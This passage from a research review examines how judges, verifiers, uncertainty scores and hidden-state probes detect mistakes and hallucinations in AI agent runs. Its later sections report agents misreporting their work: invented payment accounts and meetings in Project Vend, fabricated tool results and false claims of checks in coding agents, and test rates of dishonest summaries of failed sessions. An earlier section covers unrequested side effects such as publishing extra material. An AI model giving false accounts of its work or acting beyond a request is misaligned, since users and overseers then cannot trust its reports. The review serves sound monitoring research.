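| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 74% / 54% | 84% / 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 66% / 39% | 92% / 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 62% / 34% | 93% / 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 32% / 17% | 92% / 51% |

No judge found the first mistake in more than a third of the failed runs. This is well above chance, since a random guess on a failed software run of median length (23 steps) would be right about 4% of the time. The judges were also often close. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the first mistake in 48.7% of failed software runs, which might be enough for an engineer who will read that part of the run anyway.

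Claude Opus 4.6 scored so low on software mainly because it found no mistake in two thirds of the failed runs. In the runs it flagged, it identified the right step about 23% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Rahman and colleagues describe GPT-5.5 as a judge that flags too much and Claude Opus 4.6 as one that misses too much. This fits the software runs, but in the terminal runs Claude also flagged about half of the clean ones. A judge's bias seems to depend on the type of run as well as the model, so a company couldn't measure the bias on software runs alone and apply the same correction everywhere.

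They also conclude that failure is much easier to detect in terminal work than in software work, because the best F1 is 88% for terminal work and 70% for software. Most of this gap exists because a larger share of the terminal runs failed. A judge that flagged every run would score 86% on the terminal runs and 68% on the software runs, only about two points below the best judges in each case. A fairer measure is the flag rate on failed runs minus the flag rate on clean runs. At best, this is about 42 points for terminal work and 28 for software, so some difference remains.

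On the bioinformatics runs, whose median length is under ten steps, GPT-5.5 found the first mistake 63.2% of the time. Only 38 of those runs had failed, and they differ from the longer runs in subject as well as length. Rahman and colleagues say that accuracy also falls with length within each kind of work, but their draft has only a placeholder for the figure showing this.

### How Scout learned to find mistakes

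Scout has 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. It was trained in two stages, starting from Qwen3-4B-Thinking. It reads a run step by step and labels each step correct or incorrect.

In the first, Scout learned from worked examples. Gemini 3 Flash received each run with the annotators' labels and wrote an explanation of every verdict. The researchers had it try again until its verdicts matched the labels exactly. They trained Scout on 1,904 of these examples, all from software and terminal work. The explanations are not guaranteed to be sound, because Gemini could see the labels while writing them. Scout's explanations are therefore weaker evidence of an error's cause than its labels are of the error's location.

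In the second stage, Scout wrote four analyses of each run, and reinforcement learning favoured those with the higher rewards. The reward is

*r* = 0.7 × *R* + 0.3 × *V*,

where *V* is 1 if Scout is right about whether the run contains a mistake, and 0 otherwise. For a run with mistakes, *R* is the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, multiplied by the share of wrong steps that it labels wrong. For a clean run, *R* is 1 if Scout labels every step correct, and 0 if it flags any.

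Multiplying the two shares prevents a verifier from scoring well by calling every step correct. Suppose 3 steps of a 30-step run are wrong. A verifier that calls everything correct gets all 27 correct steps right and none of the wrong ones, so the average of the two shares would be 0.5, but their product is 0. A verifier that recognises 24 of the 27 correct steps and 2 of the 3 wrong ones has a product of 0.59 and a reward of 0.71.

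Scout also learns from its training data that a failed run can be free of mistakes. The researchers' counts imply that at least 520 of the 1,328 runs with no labelled mistake failed their tasks. This makes sense for a model that locates errors, but it means that a task may have failed even when Scout finds no mistake.

Rahman and colleagues tested Scout on 258 unseen runs, 133 of which contained mistakes. They report that it locates the first mistake more accurately than the much larger judges, without their bias, and that this also holds on the bioinformatics runs. They present the comparison in a chart, with no table of scores like the one for the six judges. The claim is plausible, since Scout had nearly 2,000 examples of how these annotators apply the rule, while the other judges had only a definition. It is much less clear how large the advantage is and whether it would hold under another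 team's labelling rule.

### Choosing among several attempts

A verifier can be useful even if nobody reads its labels, because it can score an agent's repeated attempts at a task and keep the best one. Rahman and colleagues tried this with about five attempts at each of 89 terminal tasks and three at each of 500 software tasks.

| How the attempt was chosen | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
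|---|---|---|
| By Scout | 90.2% | 78.0% |
| By Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| By Gemini 3 Flash | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| Single attempt by GPT-5.4 | 81.8% | 76.2% |
| Single attempt by Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.4% | 76.8% |

The gain in terminal work is large. In software, Scout leads Gemini 3 Flash by three tasks out of 500, which could easily be chance. In bioinformatics, choosing with Scout raised success from 50.1% to 53.2%.

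Scout may have already seen some of these tasks, because its training data include runs from TerminalBench and SWE-bench Verified. Rahman and colleagues say they kept the 258 localization test runs separate from the training data, but they don't say whether they removed the tasks used here. Labelled runs of the same task could teach a verifier what a good solution looks like. The bioinformatics result doesn't have this problem, and the gain there is much smaller than in terminal work.

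The test also doesn't show that finding the first mistake is what helped. The researchers ranked the attempts by Scout's estimated probability that each run was correct, and ignored its prediction of where the run went wrong. A verifier that was good at judging outcomes but poor at locating errors could do equally well.

The software and terminal attempts came from earlier work by another team, whose *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) scores attempts without any training. It asks an ordinary model for a score and averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model puts 60% on 8 and 40% on 9, the attempt gets 8.4, which separates attempts that would otherwise tie. Rahman and colleagues don't report a direct comparison with this method, which would show how much of Scout's advantage comes from its training.

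They also suggest that a verifier could stop an agent at its first mistake, before it causes further damage. This might be the most valuable use for long runs, but they didn't test it. For this to work, Scout would have to judge a run without seeing how it ends, and the agent would have to make good use of the warning.

### How failures change as tasks get longer

The software, terminal and bioinformatics runs differ in subject as well as length, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of length. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks by inserting more necessary steps or by joining several tasks into one. Their benchmark, HORIZON, measures a task's length by the smallest number of useful actions needed to complete it, so an agent's wasted steps don't count. Buying headphones for under $200, for example, takes at least eight actions.

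GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 were tested on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As the tasks were extended, success held fairly steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came after very few extensions in the website and robot tasks, and later in the operating system and database tasks. The task length a model can handle reliably in one kind of work is therefore a poor guide to the length it can handle in another.

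Wang, Bai and colleagues also conclude that faulty plans and forgotten information become the dominant failures as tasks get longer. The main evidence they present is a chart of failures by type of work, which doesn't show how the mix changes with task length. Their categories were also hard to apply. Two experts who labelled 40 failed runs agreed with a kappa of only 0.61. The language model that labelled the rest had a kappa of 0.84 with one human annotator. This is higher than the experts' agreement with each other, so the model may have matched that annotator's habits more than any shared standard.

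HORIZON can't supply a rate of hallucination either, because its seven categories split up similar cases. The examples for two of them, "environment" and "history error accumulation", each include an agent that carries on as if a failed command had worked. An agent that makes up the value of a missing product field comes under "instruction", and one that enters an invented name and email address on a form comes under "false assumption". All four examples would count as hallucinations when judged against the evidence the agent had.

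### Judging recordings of computer use

*AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, October 2026) tests eleven models as judges on even longer recordings, with a median of 121 steps and a maximum of 358. Human annotators, not agents, made the recordings. They wrote pairs of similar instructions, such as two versions of a design task with one different requirement, and carried out both. Swapping the instructions between the two recordings then produced failures in which a competent run did something slightly different from what the user had asked. The benchmark has 523 successes and 850 failures of this kind.

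Some judges received the whole run at once, as a series of reduced screenshots with a list of actions. Others worked as agents and used tools to open parts of the run as needed. *SAFARI*, a method for finding the source of agents' failures, takes the second approach because long runs can exceed what a model can read, and because models pay less attention to each part of a long input. The table shows results on the 528 harder cases, which the researchers selected because three other models often got them wrong.

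| Judge | How it reads the run | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | With tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | All at once | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | All at once | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | With tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | With tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | All at once | 95.2% | 43.9% | 69.5% |

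Tools for searching a long run made GPT-5.5 a better judge but Qwen 3.6 27B a worse one, so they aren't a reliable improvement. GPT-5.5 rejected many good runs, while Qwen accepted many bad ones. With tools, GPT-5.5 opened about 12 screenshots per run and cost 40 cents, far more than it costs to judge the short runs in *AgentHallu*.

The judges needed the record of how the work was done. In a further test, a judge that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot had a balanced accuracy of 49%, about the same as guessing. With the list of actions and no screenshots, it reached 58%. In one 115-step recording, someone drew a pentagon instead of the requested triangle, then recoloured and exported it as instructed, so none of the later work looked wrong.

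These scores can't be compared with those on TRAVERSE. Lù and colleagues asked only whether a run had succeeded, so a judge could answer correctly without finding the mistake. The failed runs they used also contain no invented facts or misread screens, because each person followed the original instruction exactly. Whether a departure from the swapped instruction counts as a hallucination depends on the definition.

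Judges had the most trouble identifying unwanted side effects. In these runs the requested work was complete, but the run also included something the user hadn't asked for, such as publishing extra material. Over the whole benchmark, GPT-5.5 with tools rejected the run and gave the right reason in 24% of these cases, and no other judge with tools did so in more than 12%. Some judges may have rejected more of these runs for other reasons, which would still block a bad run but would mislead anyone investigating it.

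## Detectors that use the model's own uncertainty and hidden states

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, independently of the others, completes 50 steps without an error 36% of the time. A monitor that estimates the agent's reliability at 99% per step predicts a 61% chance of an error-free run, so overestimating per-step reliability by one percentage point inflates the prediction for the whole run by more than 20 points.

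False alarms build up in the same way, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean steps will raise at least one false alarm in 63% of flawless 100-step runs. Precision also suffers because hallucinated steps are rare. If one step in 100 contains a hallucination, and a detector catches 90% of those steps but wrongly flags 5% of the others, only about 15% of its flags are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9% with no loss of recall.

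Detectors that use the model's own signals have to meet the same standard as judges. These signals include token probabilities, hidden states, stated confidence and agreement between repeated runs. Some of them take almost no extra computation to collect and are available before a tool call runs, in time to stop it.

### How dependence between steps changes the product

Multiplying the reliability of each step gives the right answer only if the steps are independent. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, illustrate this with a coin. If two steps both succeed on heads, each succeeds half the time and so does the pair. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the pair never succeeds. The product is 25% in both cases. For two steps with success probabilities *p* and *q* and correlation ρ, the chance that both succeed is

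*pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

The chance that every step in a longer run succeeds is exactly the product of each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. When errors cluster in the same runs, simply multiplying the steps' overall success rates gives too low an estimate, because more of the other runs have no errors.

Lin, Lan and colleagues compared the product of an agent's average step accuracies with its actual chance of making no error in ALFWorld, a simulated household. The agent, based on Qwen3.5-9B, made 512 attempts at 134 games, with up to 50 steps per attempt. A planner built into the simulator calculated how many actions remained, and a step counted as correct if it did not increase that number. Over 20 steps, the product was 49% and the actual chance was 62%. Over 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%.

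Some of this clustering could arise because some games are harder than others, so the researchers also compared repeated attempts at the same game. The correlation between a step's success and having no earlier errors was then only 0.035, although it rose to 0.178 and 0.395 under two stricter definitions of a correct step. Early errors seem to lead to later ones, but how strongly depends on what counts as an error.

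Because the true accuracy of each step is unknown, a monitor might multiply the agent's stated confidences instead. This adds a second error, which can work in the opposite direction from the first. In a separate test with chains of four questions, stated confidence in single answers was off by 16 to 20 percentage points on average, and the multiplied estimate for the whole chain was off by 36 to 53 points. In the one condition where answers were measurably correlated, overconfidence contributed almost ten times as much to the error as dependence did, so correcting for dependence alone would have helped little.

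### Limiting false alarms over a whole run

The 63% figure for false alarms also assumes that steps are independent. If a detector's false alarms cluster in a few runs, it will flag fewer than 63% of clean runs. A developer who doesn't know how they cluster can still limit the false-alarm rate for a run, because it is never higher than the sum of the rates for its steps. Keeping the rate below 0.05% at each step therefore keeps it below 5% over 100 steps. A threshold that strict will usually miss many hallucinations.

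A developer could also set the threshold using whole runs, by collecting 99 clean runs, recording the highest suspicion score in each, and setting the threshold at the fifth highest of those scores. A new clean run will then exceed it at most 5% of the time. This holds however the steps within a run depend on one another, because each run counts only once. But the new runs have to resemble the old ones in tasks, tools and length, and they may no longer do so once a tool changes.

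Sequential tests, which add up evidence as it arrives, offer a third option. Suppose a warning sign appears at 5% of clean steps, whatever came before, and at half of the steps after a hallucination. The monitor starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by 10 (50% divided by 5%) at each step with a warning, and by about 0.53 (50% divided by 95%) at each step without one. In a clean run, the expected score stays at 1. If the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 20, Ville's inequality guarantees false alarms in at most 5% of clean runs, however long they are. Two warnings in a row at the start would raise an alarm, but one would not. The drawback is that the score shrinks during a long clean stretch. After ten steps without a warning, it would take five in a row to reach 20.

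The basic idea of conformal prediction is to set a threshold from past cases, as with the 99 runs. In 2023, Ren and colleagues used it in KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask for help. The robot's planner scores several possible next actions, and KnowNo keeps the plausible ones using a threshold set on earlier tasks. The robot acts if one option is left and asks a person if there are more. For example, if there are two bowls on the counter, a request to fetch "the bowl" might leave two options.

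Such methods guarantee that the right option will be among the plausible ones at a chosen rate, such as 95%. If each decision has a separate 95% guarantee, the risk of at least one failure can reach 50% over ten decisions. Lin, Lan and colleagues describe later work by Kotte (2026) that sets the thresholds for all stages of a system together, so the guarantee covers the whole process. They also note that an agent's steps depend on its history, which breaks the assumption that new cases resemble old ones. A guarantee also helps only if the robot acts on it. In a 2026 benchmark by Yeke and colleagues, robotic agents tended to go ahead despite being uncertain about what they saw or could physically do.

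### Uncertainty inherited from earlier decisions

A customer with two parcels on the way asks an agent to move "my delivery". The agent picks one at random and reschedules it. After the pick, the next decision is certain, so a detector that checks only the rescheduling step detects no uncertainty. But if the same request were repeated many times, the agent would reschedule each parcel about half the time.

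Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, try to measure this hidden uncertainty. They use entropy, which is zero if the model always makes the same decision and one bit if it is equally likely to make either of two. In slightly simplified notation, the entropy of decision *y*ₜ in a task *x* is

*H*(*y*ₜ | *x*) = *H*(*y*ₜ | earlier decisions, *x*) + *I*(*y*ₜ ; earlier decisions | *x*).

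The first term is the "intrinsic" uncertainty that remains once the earlier decisions are fixed. The second is the "extrinsic" uncertainty inherited from those decisions. It is a mutual information, which measures how much knowing the earlier decisions would reduce uncertainty about the current one. In the parcel example, the rescheduling step has no intrinsic uncertainty and one bit of extrinsic uncertainty.

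Computing the second term exactly would mean following every branch. With ten options at each of eight steps, that is 100 million runs. UProp uses a much smaller sample:

1. At the first step, the model generates ten possible decisions. The method picks one of them at random, according to their probabilities, and the agent carries it out.
2. The same happens at every later step until the run ends. The result is one complete run with nine unused alternatives at each step.
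3. The method repeats this for ten runs. For eight-step runs, that takes 800 generated decisions.
4. It estimates intrinsic uncertainty from the probabilities of the generated decisions.
5. It estimates extrinsic uncertainty from how much the alternatives at earlier steps differed from the decisions the agent carried out, using a simple comparison of their text.
6. It adds the two over all steps, adjusts for the length of the run and averages over the ten runs.

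The fifth step is a major simplification. In the formula that Duan and colleagues derive, the probabilities of the current decision cancel out, so the estimate of the uncertainty inherited from earlier decisions doesn't depend on the current one. The estimate measures how varied the earlier choices looked, rather than whether their differences mattered. Two differently worded searches would add uncertainty even if they returned the same page, while two tool calls that differed by one digit in the order number would add very little, although they would move different parcels.

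UProp still did somewhat better than simpler measures at predicting whether an agent's final answer was right. On Linux tasks from the AgentBench benchmark, its average AUROC over five models was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best of seven alternatives, plain entropy averaged over the steps. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several facts, it was 0.628 against 0.593. UProp came first for four of the five models on both sets of tasks, though sometimes by only 0.002. Removing the extrinsic part lowered AUROC on the Linux tasks by 4 to 7 points, so the earlier choices seem to carry useful information even in this crude form.

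The "extrinsic" uncertainty here does not come from the environment. Duan and colleagues assume that the environment always responds the same way to the same decisions, which isn't true of a tool that times out at random. If a tool always returns a false "success", as in (b), the agent may make the same decisions in all ten runs, and UProp will then measure little uncertainty of either kind.

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the environment a separate term. It defines a run's uncertainty as the sum of the uncertainties of the initial request, every action and every observation. The observation term is hard to compute because the agent's model has no reliable probabilities for what a user or a database will return. The paper's pilot test on τ²-Bench measured only the uncertainty of actions. For GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5, token probabilities and stated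 confidence predicted success with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.69. Even a good estimate of how surprising an observation is might not expose false data, since the false records in the experiment by Xu and colleagues were often no more surprising than true ones.

### Weighted scores and simple ones

Uncertainty may matter more at some steps than at others. An agent can hesitate over the wording of a greeting without any risk to the task, while hesitation over which account to close is a bad sign. SAUP, a method that Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, therefore gives each step *n* a weight *W*ₙ, multiplies the step's uncertainty *U*ₙ by it and combines the results over *N* steps:

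*U* = √((1/*N*) Σ (*W*ₙ*U*ₙ)²).

The weight depends on the agent's situation, such as how far the run has drifted from the original question.

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested scores of this kind with five models. On the three kinds of customer service in τ²-Bench, the best weighting had an average AUROC of 0.434 for predicting success, barely above the 0.426 of the same formula without weights. Both values are below 0.5, which means that runs with less measured uncertainty were slightly more likely to fail. The best simple rule, which used only the probability of the agent's last action, scored 0.53.

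Bouchard and Chauhan could not test SAUP itself, because the original method needs separate records of the agent's thoughts and its trained version also needs labels for the agent's situation. They had neither, and they say that their results are not evidence for or against SAUP. The results do suggest that the idea is hard to apply to ordinary logs of tool calls. The simple rule was also hardly better than guessing.

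The main part of the study compares kinds of signal on these tasks and on the multi-turn tasks from the tool-use benchmark BFCL-v4. For each kind of signal, the table gives the best AUROC, averaged over models and datasets.

| Signal | Extra work for each run | Average of best AUROCs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the actions | None | 0.628 |
| The model's own assessment of the run | One extra model call | 0.691 |
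| Similar actions in repeated runs | Three more runs | 0.705 |
| Similar final messages in repeated runs | Three more runs and a small language model | 0.603 |
| Same outcome in repeated runs, according to a judge | Three more runs and three judge calls | 0.686 |

Comparing signals by their best variant favours those with many variants. Token probabilities had 12 variants and self-assessment only two, so the gap between them is probably larger than it looks. A developer would have to choose a variant in advance, and the choice matters a lot. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, averaging the probabilities of all the actions gave an AUROC of 0.73, while using only the first action gave 0.23. Across all models, datasets and variants, 91 of the 240 AUROCs for token probabilities were below 0.5, 21 of them clearly so. Most of the datasets had only 50 to 114 tasks, so small differences mean little.

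Comparing repeated runs works well when the model fails in different ways. The judge's comparison of outcomes scored 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B on airline tasks but 0.34 for GPT-4o-mini on telecom tasks. GPT-4o-mini succeeded only 11% of the time, so the judge was mostly comparing failures with each other, and it counted similar failures as agreement.

Repeating a run also has practical limits. A company can't reschedule a real delivery or send a payment three more times to see whether the agent does the same thing, so it would need a safe copy of its systems. The scores are also available only after all the runs finish. Bouchard and Chauhan tried a version that avoids this delay by keeping the conversation fixed and regenerating only the next action. In a test with GPT-4o-mini on airline tasks, its best AUROC was 0.588.

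### Confidence that goes wrong late in the run

A confidence score can rank runs well and still give misleading probabilities. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the runs scored at 70% succeed. The usual measure is expected calibration error. With predictions grouped into bins by confidence, it is the average gap between mean confidence and actual success rate in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. Good calibration alone isn't enough, because a monitor that always gave the agent's average success rate would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish runs that succeed from runs that fail.

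Lin, Lan and colleagues extend this measure to forecasts made during a run. After every step, the agent states how likely it is to complete the task, and they compare each forecast with the final outcome. They recommend reporting early and late forecasts separately, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, suppose an agent always says 60%, but 80% of the runs that reach an early step succeed and 40% of those that reach a late step do. The combined error can then be zero, even though the forecasts at each step are 20 points off.

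The experiments show this is a real problem. The table gives the average forecast minus the actual success rate, in percentage points. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the agent has at most six steps to answer each one.

| Agent and task | Runs that succeed | Early in the run | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +25 | +61 |
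| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +30 | +83 |

All four agents were overconfident late in the run, though the late figure for Gemini comes from only 13 forecasts. This is probably because successful runs tend to end early, so a run that is still going will probably fail. With Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA, 77% of the runs that took three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the limit. The agents did not lower their forecasts enough to reflect this.

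Applying the same correction to the forecasts at every step made the problem harder to see. For Qwen2.5-32B, it reduced the combined calibration error from 12.5 to 2.8 percentage points but left the late forecasts about as wrong as before.

Because the length of a run is so informative about its outcome, the protocol compares every score with a baseline that uses only the current step number. In ALFWorld, both agents' forecasts did worse than this baseline at ranking runs and on both measures of their probabilities. Llama-3.1-8B's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.29, which means the agent tended to be more confident in runs that later failed. On HotpotQA, where most runs were short, the step number was almost useless for predicting whether Gemini would succeed, and Gemini's forecasts ranked runs better. A company would therefore have to test on its own tasks whether an agent's stated confidence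 adds any information beyond the step number.

The baseline should not use the total length of the run, which is unknown until the agent finishes. On HotpotQA, adding run length raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.65. Any detector tested on finished runs could get the same unfair advantage if its score depends on run length. For example, a score that sums uncertainty over all steps grows as the run gets longer.

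### Probes for wrong tool calls

Hidden states may contain information that doesn't appear in a model's stated confidence. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect wrong tool calls before they run. The method has four steps:

1. They take a conversation from a public dataset in which the right tool call is known, remove the call and have the model respond.
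2. They label the response as hallucinated if its tool or arguments differ from the known call, after removing differences in format.
3. They save the hidden states of the model's last layer at the start of the tool's name, across the arguments and at the closing bracket.
4. They train a small neural network to predict the label from these hidden states.

While the agent is running, the probe estimates the probability that each new call is wrong. If that probability is too high, the software can block the call or ask the user to confirm it. The probe needs very little extra computation because the model has already produced the hidden states while writing the call.

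The researchers tested the method on calculator, finance, health, sustainability and shopping tasks. For comparison, they had the model write each call three times and flagged calls whose three versions didn't agree.

| | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of calls labelled hallucinated | 24% | 43% | 17% |
| Hallucinated calls that the probe catches | 53% | 61% | 62% |
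| Correct calls that the probe flags | 3% | 18% | 24% |
| Accuracy of the probe | 86% | 73% | 74% |
| Accuracy of never flagging anything | 76% | 57% | 83% |
| Hallucinated calls that repetition catches | 79% | 73% | 45% |
| Accuracy of repetition | 95% | 94% | 94% |

The probes flag wrong calls much more often than correct ones, but for Qwen-7B the probe was less accurate than a detector that never flags anything. Healy and colleagues report that their method has higher recall than repetition for all three models, but they averaged recall over correct and hallucinated calls. Repetition caught more of the hallucinated calls for two of the three models.

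The probes' scores may also include calls used to train them. The researchers planned to keep a fifth of the data for testing, but the counts in their results for GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B add up to all 2,411 calls. The results for repetition also seem to come from a different mix of calls. If 43% of Llama's calls were hallucinated and repetition caught 73% of them with no false alarms, its accuracy would be about 88%, not the reported 94%.

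The label is broader than hallucination judged against the agent's evidence. A sensible call that differs from the reference and an answer given without a tool both count as hallucinated. The probe also assesses only the call. In the delivery example, the agent makes the right call in all four variants, and any error is in the message it writes afterwards.

Even the best of these probes would raise many false alarms in ordinary use. If one call in 100 were wrong, and the probe for GPT-OSS-20B kept its 53% recall and 3% false-alarm rate, only about 15% of the calls it flagged would be wrong. If its false alarms were independent, it would also flag at least one call in about 60% of error-free runs of 30 calls.

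The step-by-step detector in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* also has to control false alarms over many steps. But a long chain of reasoning contains no new observations, so success there would not show that a detector can handle conflicting or missing tool outputs.

A more serious concern is that a probe may not work outside its training data. The detectors that Dubanowska and colleagues tested in 2025 mostly did not. Healy and colleagues did not test their probes on new tools. Some tools are probably harder to call correctly than others, and the hidden state at the tool's name may be enough to identify the tool. A probe could then score well by learning which tools the model often gets wrong, without detecting errors in individual calls.

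To help settle this, researchers could compare the probe with a rule that predicts each tool's average error rate, and could also train the probe on some tools and test it on others. If it did no better than chance on the tools it wasn't trained on, companies would have to retrain it whenever they added a tool.

### Confident mistakes and honest doubt

All these methods assume that a model is less certain when it is wrong. Suppose an agent has learned to announce success after every timeout. It gives its message a high probability, writes much the same thing on each run and reports high confidence. Token probabilities, repeated runs and stated confidence would all miss the false claim in (a). A probe might catch it, but only if the hidden states differ from those that produce a well-supported message and its training data contained similar cases.

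At the first error in an ALFWorld run, Qwen3.5-9B's stated confidence in its action was 86% and Llama-3.1-8B's was 84%. These errors were not necessarily hallucinations, but the figures show that an agent's stated confidence may give little warning of a mistake. Qwen's 86% was probably higher than its usual confidence, because it was right at about 96% of steps and typically understated its accuracy by 20 to 30 points.

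Detectors can also make the opposite mistake of treating doubt as a sign of hallucination. After a timeout, a careful agent might retry, look up the order or tell the customer that it couldn't confirm the change. Its decisions would vary from run to run and its stated confidence should fall, even though in each case it claims no more than it knows.

| What the agent does | Uncertainty | Hallucination, judged on its evidence? |
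|---|---|---|
| Always announces success after a timeout | Low | Yes |
| Retries, checks or admits that it doesn't know after a timeout | High | No |
| Repeats a false "success" message from a tool | Low | No |
| Sometimes announces success after a timeout and sometimes checks | High | Only when it announces success |

Differences between repeated runs can come from the agent's environment as well as its own uncertainty. Bouchard and Chauhan simulated the user again in every run, so their measures reflect the variability of the agent and the user together. In a live system, one run might get a timeout and the next a confirmation. The agent would then have good reason to act differently, but a detector based on agreement would treat the difference as uncertainty.

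A single score also doesn't show how the agent should respond to the uncertainty. The agent should ask the user if a request is ambiguous, look up any fact it lacks, and repeat the call or use another source if a tool is unreliable. Lin, Lan and colleagues therefore distinguish these causes of uncertainty, but most of the scores above combine them.

Whether to interrupt an agent depends on whether its mistake could be undone, as well as on how likely it is to fail. An agent can close a file it opened by mistake, but it can't take back an email sent to the wrong person. Lin, Lan and colleagues recommend estimating how much an intervention would improve the expected result compared with letting the agent continue. In the delivery example, making the agent check the order is worthwhile after a timeout but not after a "success" message that is nearly always right.

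## False reports of completed work by deployed agents

The agent that confirms a delivery change after a timeout is a made-up example, but developers and users have described real agents that claimed to have done things they had not. Some of these accounts describe single incidents, and others report results from tests that developers run before releasing a model.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

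In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, helped run the experiment and did the physical work. The agent chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history was too long for its context window.

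The agent made several claims that nothing it had seen supported, including these three:

| What the agent claimed | What was true | How people found out |
|---|---|---|
| Customers should pay into a certain Venmo account | The agent had made up the account | Anthropic doesn't say |
| It had discussed restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs | There was no such person | A real Andon Labs employee pointed it out |
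| Anthropic's security team had told it that its belief in being a person was an April Fool's joke | No such meeting took place | Staff saw the meeting in the agent's notes |

Anthropic does not report a tool failure behind any of these claims, but the set-up did mislead the agent. Its instructions said it was using email when it was using Slack, and nobody told it that Andon Labs was also its wholesaler. This might have contributed to its confusion about people and meetings, but it hardly explains an invented payment account. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode.

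The invented meeting would be the hardest of the three for a detector to catch, because the agent recorded it in its notes. When the agent rereads its notes, they become part of its context, so a judge that compared a later claim with that context would find support for it. To catch the error, the judge would have to check whether any message or tool output supported the note when the agent wrote it.

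The model is now old, and Anthropic has since run a second phase of the experiment with an upgraded one. The customers were also unusual, since many were Anthropic employees who tried to make the agent misbehave.

### Reports from coding work

Tool faults seem to play a larger part in some user reports about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. yurukusa (2026), an independent user, describes cases in which the agent starts several tool calls at once, the software cancels some of them, and the model fills in the empty results as if the calls had worked. Nobody has verified these reports, but they fit the earlier experiments in which agents fabricated more often when a tool's response didn't clearly signal failure. If the agent reported results it never received, it hallucinated, even though the software caused them to be missing.

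*Claude Opus 4.8*, a post by the blogger thezvi, lists failures from Anthropic's account of that model. In one, Claude said it was watching pull requests (proposed code changes) when it wasn't. In another, it falsely claimed to have checked which model had produced a transcript. Thezvi thinks Claude could have done the work but took a shortcut.

Such cases show that false reports happen, but not how often. People tend to write about striking failures, and they can't write about false reports that nobody noticed. The number of successful runs is also usually unknown, so ten known cases of invented results could come from a thousand runs or a million.

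### Rates from developers' own tests

Developers publish test results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two tests of honest reporting. In one, the model fails if it gives a misleading final message about a coding task, for example by falsely claiming to have run a check or to be working in the background. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed four times as often as Astra. In the other test, the model gets a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if it doesn't acknowledge this in its final message.

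Two secondary sources give figures for Anthropic's models. *Honesty & Hallucinations* (hugobowne) summarises a test with prompts that call for a tool the model doesn't have. Earlier models often made up both the tool call and its result. Digital Applied (2026) reports a test in which models summarise a coding session with failing tests and unfinished features.

| Failure | Earlier model | Later model |
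|---|---|---|
| Does not admit that the search tool is unavailable | GPT-5.6 Sol: 77.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 1.6% |
| Acts as if it had a missing tool | Claude Opus 4.6: 74.0% | Claude Mythos Preview: 15.2% |
| Writes a dishonest summary of a failed coding session | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 65.2% | Claude Opus 4.8: 3.7% |

The improvements are large at both companies, but these rates don't reflect ordinary use. OpenAI chose coding tasks likely to bring out dishonest behaviour and left out the standard instructions that discourage such behaviour in its products. The search test also counts it as a failure when a model doesn't mention the search tool, though a model that answers correctly from memory may have told the user nothing false.

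The size of the improvement also depends on details of the test. When OpenAI first published the card, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate in the search test was ten times Astra's. OpenAI later updated the test slightly, and the figures in the table now imply a ratio of nearly 50. Astra's rate rose to between 2.5% and 3.3% when the model worked to a simulated deadline, which is still low.

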